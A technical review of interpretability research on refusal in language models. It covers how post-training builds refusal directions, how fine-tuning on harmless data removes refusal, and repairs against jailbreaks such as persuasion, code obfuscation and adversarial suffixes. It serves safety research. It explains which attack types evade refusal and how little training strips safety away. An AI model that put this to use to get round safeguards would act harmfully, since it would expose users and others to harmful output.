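Weng and colleagues compared each of their 18 chat models with its base model. Probes could already decode harm in the base models. Post-training did not systematically raise the probes' AUC on either attention or MLP updates, and it made harm somewhat harder to decode from MLP updates.

Refusal writing changed much more. The total that MLP blocks wrote in response to harmful requests rose in all 18 pairs, and the total from attention blocks rose in 12. The table gives typical values.

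| Measure | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| MLP writing against refusal, per unit in favour | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Attention writing against refusal, per unit in favour | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| MLP preference for refusal words over control words | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Attention preference for refusal words over control words | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of layers | 23% | 64% |

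In base models, the MLP preference was close to 1, where 1 means no preference, and what the MLP blocks wrote was spread about evenly across the layers.

These figures compare chat models inside their chat template with base models outside it. The researchers' plain-text test on six models removes that difference, because the base versions received the same prompts:

| Model | Total MLP writing, base → chat | Last-quarter share, base → chat |
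|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% |

Total refusal writing rose in every pair, though only slightly in two. The share from the last quarter of layers rose in only two pairs. So with matched prompts, post-training still strengthens refusal writing but doesn't reliably move it towards the last layers. Five of the six base models already leaned slightly towards refusal words on harmful requests.

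Post-training teaches a model everything about being an assistant, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

### When the directions form in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo-3-7B through 25 saved states from pretraining and post-training. The moral subspace, the set of directions that separates moral from neutral text, formed early. After 1,000 training steps, its cosine similarity to its final pretraining version was already 0.869, and it later reached 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning on example replies then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, lowering the similarity to 0.757. The later stages of post-training hardly moved it.

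Reblitz-Richardson looked for an early form of refusal by computing a direction in the base model from harmful and harmless requests. Its cosine with the finished chat model's refusal direction was 0.155, whereas 95 per cent of comparable random directions fell below 0.070, so the two are related, but weakly. Noise is unlikely to explain the weak match, because directions computed from random halves of the prompts were almost identical. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the early direction settled into its final form while its cosine with the later one stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so the base model was not gradually approaching the later refusal direction.

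The paper exaggerates the contrast by comparing the refusal direction's 0.155, measured across post-training, with the moral subspace's 0.999, measured between two pretraining states. The moral subspace's figure across post-training is 0.757. This is still far above 0.155, so the conclusion that post-training mostly builds the refusal direction anew looks sound for this model.

The direction that the paper calls a precursor of refusal is actually a harm direction, because it comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests in a model not yet trained to refuse. If harm and refusal are separate signals, the cosine between their directions should be low. Comparing requests that the base model declined with ones it answered would better test whether refusal itself has a precursor.

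### Which weights carry refusal

The weight-copying experiment in *Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training. RealSafe-R1-7B is a DeepSeek reasoning model further trained on about 15,000 safety examples, so it differs from the original mainly in that training. The researchers also used a Llama-3.1-8B model and a safety-trained version of it. They tested each hybrid on 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks, chosen because the safety-trained model refused them and the original answered them.

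| Weights copied into the original | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| RealSafe, MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Llama, attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |

Transferring MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as transferring attention weights, with the smallest difference being 27 refusals out of 30 against 10. On 100 new harmful prompts, the RealSafe MLP weights produced 61 refusals and the attention weights 8. The MLP weights also caused refusals on 33 of 100 harmless prompts chosen because they tend to provoke over-refusal. The safety-trained model refused all the harmful prompts during selection, so the MLP weights alone don't account for everything it learned.

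The researchers then copied MLP weights in groups of four layers. Layers 8 to 11, numbered from 0, were the most useful group in all six searches, but on the 100 new prompts they produced only 13 refusals on their own. The next best group produced 11. Copying all the weights in the second half of the network produced 44 refusals, compared with 24 for the first half, even though layers 8 to 11 are in the first half. In the Llama pair, the first half did better than the second. The middle layers matter, but no single group of four contains most of the refusal behaviour.

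Adding a group lowered refusal at least once in five of the six searches. In one of them, RealSafe fell from 24 refusals with six groups to 19 with all seven. Part of that fall is probably luck. At each step the search kept the group that scored best on the same prompts used to report the result, so chance inflates its highest scores. The corresponding fall on the larger set, from 64 to 61, could easily be chance.

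The Llama results are better evidence that the groups interact. Llama's eight MLP groups produced three TwinPrompt refusals in total when copied one at a time, and 21 when copied together. On AdvBench, they produced one and 17. Most refusals in that model needed changes in many layers at once.

### Three ways of teaching refusal

Nguyen and colleagues (September 2026) asked whether the training method shapes the circuit, the set of components that produces refusal. They trained base versions of three models in three ways: imitating example replies, imitating replies with written reasoning, and ORPO, a preference method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of plain and disguised harmful requests. The second is the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

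| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Example replies | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| Replies with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| Preferences | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Preference training gave the fewest harmful answers, but it also used a different set of prompts, which may explain part of the result. Training on reasoning gave Gemma by far the best balance between the two kinds of error.

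Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. In all three models, the directions from training on example replies and on preferences were closer to each other than to the one from training on reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the direction's relative size peaked in the later-middle layers after training on example replies or preferences, but grew gradually through the network after training on reasoning. This gradual growth was measured at the prompt, and a model that reasons before it answers may form its refusal later in the text, so the growth does not necessarily mean that its refusal is spread over more layers.

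The circuits also differed, but less consistently. The shift from attention to MLP blocks in Llama did not occur in Qwen, where MLP blocks dominated under every method. Component rankings were unstable in some models. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.39 for the preference-trained Gemma, compared with 0.93 for the reasoning-trained one. Claims about particular heads and blocks in the preference-trained Gemma are therefore unreliable.

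Steering towards refusal worked better at the layers where the direction was relatively large than at those where patching had its largest effect. In the reasoning-trained Gemma, it cut harmful answers to jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points at the first set of layers and 5.8 at the second. The second set lay mostly near the output, where patches have large effects in any model.

Nguyen and colleagues tested three methods on three models and concluded that there is a "trilemma", because no method could at once spread refusal over many components, preserve the model's other abilities and leave refusal easy to correct with small edits. These results don't show that the three properties conflict, because an untested method might combine them.

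### Losing refusal to harmless training

Further training can remove refusal even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on about a hundred ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and also on a set 50 times larger. They compared updating all the weights with using LoRA, which trains only small added matrices.

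| Later training | Harmful answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Small set, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Small set, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Large set, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Small set, all weights | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Small set, LoRA | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| Large set, LoRA | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. It reduced the rate of harmful answers to zero, but training all the weights on the small set then raised it to between 60 and 86 per cent. A Llama model with preference-based safety training ended at 67 per cent.

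The paper describes the loss of general ability as mild, but training on the small set removed almost a third of Llama's MMLU score above guessing. Some of Llama's lost refusal could therefore be part of wider damage. Qwen lost much less knowledge, while its harmful answers rose by 56 points. Llama also lost much less knowledge when trained with LoRA on the large set, and its harmful answers rose by 39 points. These two cases are better evidence that a model can lose refusal while keeping most of its other abilities.

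Guo and colleagues used the logit lens to examine the model's layers as it processed harmful prompts. Before the harmless training, the scores for refusal words overtook those for compliance words in the late layers. Afterwards, refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but compliance scores rose earlier and ended higher. They conclude that the refusal signal survives and that compliance overrides it.

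The measurement supports a weaker claim because the analysis covers only harmful prompts. The margin is the score of the top refusal word minus the score of the top compliance word. Scores for common opening words might also rise in the late layers on harmless prompts, so the surviving rise can't be tied to harm without comparing the two kinds of prompt.

### What the 96.9 per cent figure can show

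Guo and colleagues also patched states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the position before the reply. Patching the last layer restored 96.9 per cent of the refusal margin, and they call that layer the dominant cause of the change.

As with any last-layer patch, near-total recovery was almost guaranteed. Let $x$ be the last-layer state, $W$ the final normalisation and output matrix, and $m(x; W)$ the margin they produce. The reported effect is then

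$$\frac{m(x_{\text{safe}}; W_{\text{tuned}}) - m(x_{\text{tuned}}; W_{\text{tuned}})}{m(x_{\text{safe}}; W_{\text{safe}}) - m(x_{\text{tuned}}; W_{\text{tuned}})}$$

If the later training had left $W$ unchanged, the top and bottom would be identical and the effect would be exactly 100 per cent, whichever layer was damaged. The missing 3.1 per cent presumably comes from small changes in $W$. So the figure suggests that the fine-tuned model still converts final states into words in nearly the same way, but it doesn't show which earlier layers are at fault. Copying the safe model's weights back a few layers at a time would test that more directly.

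The paper's other argument for the final layers concerns sharpness, or how strongly the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in the weights. For harmful prompts $x_i$ with refusals $y_i$, the researchers computed

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

for each block of weights $\theta$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability, and took the largest eigenvalue of $F$. Safety training lowered this value about a hundredfold in most layers. Harmless training then raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output weights, compared with 1.2-fold for a control based on science questions.

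This kind of sharpness may result from a model losing its tendency to refuse. The gradient $g_i$ is close to zero when the model gives a refusal a probability near 1, and it grows when refusals become unlikely. Sharpness should therefore fall when a model learns to refuse and rise when it stops, whatever the mechanism. This doesn't explain why sharpness kept falling in the middle layers, so how it varies with depth may still partly reflect where the training acted.

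Quick recovery is better evidence that information about harm survives. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero after training on the small set, and 50 did so after training on the large one. Ten examples could hardly teach a model what counts as harmful, but they could teach it to refuse almost everything. The paper checks the repaired models on general-ability benchmarks, which would not reveal this because they do not measure over-refusal. Starting the reply with an apology, without any training, also cut harmful answers from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in one Llama model and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in another.

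### Whether safety training is shallow

Researchers often summarise such results by calling safety training shallow. Nguyen and colleagues trace the term to a 2025 paper by Qi and colleagues, who used it for defences that reach only a few tokens into the reply. Reblitz-Richardson gives a version about internal computation, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge of harm and morality, and post-training leaves most of it intact.
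2. Post-training builds refusal as a separate computation.
3. That computation draws on only a small part of what the model knows.
4. A small change can therefore remove refusal without removing the knowledge.

The comparison of 18 models and the history of OLMo-3 support the first two steps fairly well. Support for the third is weaker. It rests mainly on OLMo-3, and Llama-3.1-8B is an exception in Reblitz-Richardson's own results because its refusal draws on moral content broadly. If refusal were fragile because it relied on a narrow input, Llama's refusal should be harder to remove than that of other models. But training on the small harmless set damaged refusal at least as much in Llama as in Qwen2.5.

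A mechanism can also be large when its input is narrow. In OLMo-3, it takes 67 attention heads to account for 80 per cent of what the heads specifically contribute to the refusal direction, and MLP blocks supply 38 per cent of everything written to that direction. The weight-copying results likewise suggest that training changed many layers. A single direction can be easy to erase because many components write to it.

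Inferring shallowness from fragility has another problem. Harmless examples train compliance directly, because the model answers in every one of them. They don't contradict what the model knows about science, so the science control is too easy. A fairer control would be another habit from post-training that the new examples also contradict, such as ending every reply with a fixed sentence. If that habit disappeared just as fast, fragility would be a general property of habits learned in post-training, and refusal would not be unusually shallow.

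## What attempted repairs show about the cause

If a model recognises that a request is harmful and fails only to turn that recognition into a refusal, strengthening the link between the two should restore refusal without teaching the model anything new about harm. Several groups have built repairs on this idea, so each repair also tests it.

A successful repair is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may have worked for another reason. By Bayes' rule,

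$$\frac{P(\text{weak link} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{other cause} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{weak link})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{other cause})} \times \frac{P(\text{weak link})}{P(\text{other cause})}$$

Training a model to refuse more of everything would reduce harmful answers whether the fault lay in recognition or in the link. The first ratio on the right would then be close to 1, and we would learn almost nothing about the cause from the success. We would learn more from a selective effect. Repairing the link should reduce harmful answers to requests with a strong harm signal, make little difference for those with a weak one, and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

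### Repairs that keep the model's weights

The most direct repair is Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, which uses the harmfulness signal to flag a request regardless of whether the model would refuse it. On persuasion jailbreaks in Qwen2, it caught 75 per cent of the harmful requests, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier that reads the text, caught 17.8 per cent.

For these jailbreaks, Qwen2's internal states contained information about harm that a dedicated classifier mostly missed. This supports the claim that recognition was intact. It does not explain why Qwen2 failed to refuse, because Latent Guard does not use the model's refusal mechanism. Such a detector also cannot catch jailbreaks that also weaken the harm signal.

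Weng and colleagues' Sentinel still relies on the model to refuse. Just before the model answers, a small classifier uses the layer-by-layer values behind the perception and decision scores to predict one of four outcomes: a successful jailbreak, a correct refusal, an over-refusal or an ordinary answer. Depending on the prediction, Sentinel either adds nothing or follows the request with a reminder to be safe, helpful or both.

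The table gives averages over eight models.

| Reminder | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Ordinary requests refused | Over-refused requests refused again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.97% | 0.00% | 88.73% |
| Helpfulness, on every prompt | 68.22% | 0.00% | 59.95% |
| Safety, on every prompt | 30.45% | 2.90% | 85.24% |
| Sentinel, perception only | 39.94% | 0.00% | 74.32% |
| Sentinel, decision only | 37.15% | 0.26% | 67.47% |
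| Sentinel, both | 35.17% | 0.13% | 55.72% |

The researchers chose jailbreak prompts that had already worked on each model and harmless requests that each model had already refused, so the 95.97 per cent is not a normal success rate for jailbreaks. Comparisons between the rows are still fair because every row uses the same prompts.

A safety reminder on every prompt stopped more jailbreaks than Sentinel did. The internal scores mainly help by sparing harmless requests from that reminder.

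One added reminder made the models refuse most of these jailbreaks, so they were evidently capable of refusing them. But the reminder may have improved recognition as well as the link between recognition and refusal, because a model may process a request differently when the prompt mentions safety. The added text may also have stopped some jailbreaks just by disrupting them. Even the helpfulness reminder, which should if anything encourage compliance, stopped more than a quarter of the jailbreaks.

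Sentinel's success does not confirm its diagnosis either. It normally answers any predicted jailbreak with the same safety reminder, whether the model failed to recognise the harm or failed to write a refusal. The classifier may also have learned to identify where a prompt came from, since the jailbreaks were produced by four known attack methods and the over-refused requests were drawn from two benchmarks. The researchers kept versions of the same request together when they split the data, but did not hold out whole attack methods.

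Reducing the layer-by-layer values to one perception score and one decision score raised Sentinel's average across the three error rates from 30.3 to 39.3 per cent. Putting the safety reminder on every prompt gave 39.5 per cent. Most of Sentinel's advantage therefore comes from detail that the two summary scores leave out.

*SafeDepth* also keeps the original weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct but adds a router. For each token, at each of the 32 layers, the router either runs the layer or replaces most of its computation with a small adapter. The router first learns to save computation without harming the model's answers.

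The researchers then refine the router using requests that led to harmful answers. They change the choice at one layer for all the prompt tokens and generate the whole answer again. If the new answer is safe, they look for single tokens, or small groups of changes, that have the same effect. With $S(G)$ as the router's score for a change $G$, the router learns to prefer the successful changes by minimising

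$$-\log \frac{\sum_{G \in \text{successful}} e^{S(G)}}{\sum_{G \in \text{tested}} e^{S(G)}}$$

A further term protects choices that already give safe and useful answers.

| | FlexiDepth | New router | All layers run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 41.67% | 30.21% | 8.33% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 11.95% | 5.72% | 3.77% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 55.44% | 25.25% | 9.00% |
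| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 12.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| School maths accuracy | 65.7% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.5% | 58.8% | 67.0% |

The new router closed about three quarters of the gap between FlexiDepth and the full model on HarmBench, but only a third of it on WildJailbreak. It used 30 per cent less computation than the full model on the maths problems, but 35 per cent more on WildJailbreak because its answers there were about twice as long.

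FlexiDepth differs from the new system in more than safety training, so it is fairer to compare the new router before and after its safety stage. That stage lowered harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 46.8 to 30.2 per cent and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 15.2 to 4.0 per cent. It also reduced maths accuracy by about one point and increased computation by 5 per cent.

Both kinds of error fell, so the router did not simply make the model refuse more. Only the router changed during this stage, so the model's existing layers could already produce the extra refusals. However, the router reads each token's internal state and was trained on harmful requests. It may have become a separate harm detector that picks a path ending in refusal whenever a request looks dangerous. If so, the model's own recognition of harm would explain less of the improvement.

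### Training the two directions together

*HARC* tries to repair the link by fine-tuning. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the state at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine between the state at a template token just after it and the refusal direction. At two to four chosen layers, the method minimises

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

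on harmful prompts and

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

on harmless ones. The margin $m$ is 0.5, so each term in the harmful loss disappears once its cosine reaches that value. The same losses apply to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, using the two directions computed from answers. The full loss is

$$L = \lambda_c L_{\text{prompt}} + \lambda_{cr} L_{\text{response}} + \lambda_{kl} L_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_{ce} L_{\text{CE}}$$

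where $L_{\text{KL}}$ keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's and $L_{\text{CE}}$ trains the model to write refusals to harmful ones.

The loss raises the refusal signal on every prompt labelled harmful, whether or not the harm signal is strong, and it also raises the harm signal. The paper calls this coupling, but the loss does not make one signal depend on the other. An improvement could therefore come from better recognition of harm, a stronger link between recognition and refusal, or ordinary refusal training.

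| Kind of jailbreak | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic rewriting | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.748 → 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.728 → 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.637 → 0.010 |
| Code obfuscation | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 |
| Average | 0.430 → 0.092 | 0.632 → 0.133 |

The paper's average attack success rates fell 4.67-fold in Llama and 4.75-fold in Qwen. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the mean rating to run from 0 to 1, so these rates are not shares of prompts. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful, or that every answer was a 2, the rating for a warning or general information.

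The side effects were small in these two models. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts fell from 10.9 to 3.5 per cent in Llama and from 9.1 to 2.6 per cent in Qwen, and general ability hardly changed. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, refusals of a second set of harmless requests rose from 2.7 to 14.8 per cent.

The researchers trained versions without the direction losses to see what those losses contributed, and tested these versions on every kind of jailbreak in the table except nested fiction.

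| Training | Llama, jailbreak score | Llama, XSTest refusals | Qwen, jailbreak score | Qwen, XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal training and $L_{\text{KL}}$ | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| Full method | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Refusal training with $L_{\text{KL}}$ produced about 70 per cent of the improvement in Llama and half in Qwen. The direction losses accounted for the rest and also made the models refuse fewer harmless prompts. This is fairly good evidence that these losses do something useful beyond teaching the model to refuse.

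The results across jailbreaks only partly fit the explanation that the link between recognising harm and refusing is weak. Code obfuscation leaves little harm signal in the prompt, and the repair helped least against it, as this explanation predicts. But in Llama, semantic rewriting lowers the harm signal at the end of the prompt below that of ordinary requests, and the repair still stopped nearly all of these attacks. *HARC* explains this by saying that the harm signal returns during the answer, where the response loss can act on it. However, training with the prompt loss alone lowered the score for semantic rewriting more (to 0.080) than training with the response loss alone (to 0.110). Plain refusal training, with neither direction losses nor $L_{\text{KL}}$, lowered it further, to 0.047.

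The paper's explanation for the failure on code obfuscation is also doubtful. The suggested reason is that the loss has almost no gradient on these prompts because their states are nearly at right angles to both directions. But the gradient of a cosine $p$ with respect to the state $h$ has length $\sqrt{1-p^2}/\lVert h \rVert$, which is largest at right angles, where $p = 0$. A simpler possibility is that the training set contained few harmful requests written as code, and that what the model learned from other requests did not carry over to them.

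Persona framings would have made a better test, because they suppress only the refusal signal and leave the harm signal strong. After training, the model's internal states for these prompts moved close to those for plain harmful requests, but the researchers did not report how often persona framings still got harmful answers.

### Strengthening the components

Chu and colleagues changed the weights without any training. For each detection head, refusal head and safety neuron they selected, they multiplied the weights $W$ through which it writes to the residual stream:

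$$W \leftarrow \alpha W$$

The attempted repair doubled the output of the top 3 per cent of attention heads of each kind and increased the output of the top 1 per cent of neurons by half. The table shows the average share of safe answers across six models when the prompts included adversarial suffixes.

| Components strengthened | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Detection heads | 66% |
| Refusal heads | 64% |
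| Safety neurons | 72% |
| Both kinds of head | 75% |
| All three | 86% |

Strengthening the detection heads helped as much as strengthening the refusal heads, but this doesn't settle whether recognition was intact. The suffixes may have weakened detection, or a stronger harm signal may have got through a link that was still weak. Damping the attention block that opposes refusal in Sarvam-30B is a cleaner test because it strengthens neither the harm signal nor the components that produce refusals.

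Further strengthening sometimes reduced safety. In Llama 3, strengthening the safety neurons in addition to both kinds of head lowered the share of safe answers to plain harmful requests from 100 to 91 per cent. Scaling the heads much more strongly made most of the models less safe than they were originally.

Chu and colleagues then made the best combination for each model permanent and built new suffixes against the edited models. According to the paper's summary, safe answers rose from 43.2 to 69.7 per cent and accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 1.7 percentage points. Averaging the results for individual models instead gives 70.7 per cent safe answers and a 2.0-point fall in accuracy. By either set of figures, the new suffixes undid more than a third of the gain seen with the original ones.

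The edit also raised the average refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 34 to 41 per cent. Perplexity in Llama 2 rose from 11.6 to 18.4, a sign that the edit disturbed the model's ordinary language ability.

SmoothLLM, a defence that does not use the model's internals, worked almost as well against suffixes. It makes small random changes to several copies of the prompt and combines the results. Across three models, 97 per cent of the answers to suffix prompts were safe with SmoothLLM, compared with 98 per cent for the scaled models. Small changes to a suffix easily stop it working, so a defence can block suffixes without repairing the path from detection to refusal. SmoothLLM needs several runs per prompt, whereas the scaled weights add no computation once they are in place.

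### A gap that steering did not close

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026) shows how hard it can be to make a model act on information that a probe can decode. The study tested four ways of correcting errors in clinical triage (picking out the patients who need urgent care). The 400 test cases were 144 hazards, such as dangerous drug combinations, and 256 benign cases. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's written replies caught only 65 of the hazards, or 45.1 per cent.

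The paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points, but this compares an AUC with a catch rate, which are different measures. A fairer comparison would use the probe's catch rate at Qwen's false-alarm rate, which was 15.6 per cent of benign cases. If the probe's scores for hazardous and benign cases followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 97 per cent of hazards at that rate, and the gap would be nearly the same.

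The probe may owe part of its score to how the researchers assembled the cases. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell these two sources apart would already have an AUC of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144} + \frac{188}{256}\right) \approx 0.83$$

The evaluation used keyword matching to judge whether a reply had identified a hazard, so it may also have missed some replies that described the danger in other words.

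| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing named concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Activating sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steering at the layer the logit lens picked out | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Steering from missed towards caught hazards, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The model Steerling-8B passes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts. Changing random concepts corrected 26 missed hazards but lost 29 correct detections, so the hazard concepts had no special effect. The autoencoder result is hard to interpret because activating random features also changed nothing, and the intervention may have been too weak to affect any answer.

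The best method, a form of steering, corrected about a quarter of the missed hazards. At a tenth of the strength, steering in the same direction corrected five hazards, while steering in a random direction corrected seven. The strongest setting tested worked best, so Basu and colleagues may not have found the limit of what steering can do.

Triage is probably harder to repair than refusal of harmful requests. Safety training gives a chat model a stock response to harmful requests, and steering can trigger that response. Qwen2.5-7B is a general-purpose model, and there is no sign that its training linked medical hazards to a comparable warning, so researchers may have to create that link rather than strengthen an existing one. A correct triage reply must also help the patient, so pushing the model towards "I can't help" would make the reply worse.

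The study is therefore consistent with the successful repairs of refusal. It shows that even when a probe's AUC is high, a simple intervention may not make the model use what the probe decodes.

### What a success or a failure proves

A failed repair is hard to interpret because the researcher may have used the wrong strength, layer or token position. The failure is evidence against a weak link between recognising harm and refusing as the cause only if the same intervention is known to work on other requests in the same model.

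If a successful repair also strengthened the harm signal, better recognition could explain the result. None of the four repairs that rely on the model's own refusal held this signal fixed while changing only how later layers used it, although the safety stage of *SafeDepth* came close by leaving the language model's weights unchanged.

New attacks designed to beat a repair could provide more evidence about the cause. If the repair has tied refusal to the harm signal, jailbreaks that beat it should work mainly by hiding the harm, and their harm readings should be low. If their readings are still high, the link remains weak. Chu and colleagues built new attacks against their edited models but did not report harm readings for them, and *HARC* was not tested against attacks designed around its method. HARC's protection was also no more durable than that of ordinary refusal training, since further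 training on a small number of harmful examples removed both about as quickly.

A stronger test would train the link between recognising harm and refusing on some categories of harm and leave others out. If the model already recognises the omitted categories, refusal should return for them too, most reliably for requests with strong harm readings. The controls would be ordinary refusal training on the same examples and harmless requests in the same disguises. If both kinds of training worked equally well, there would be no reason to credit the repaired link.
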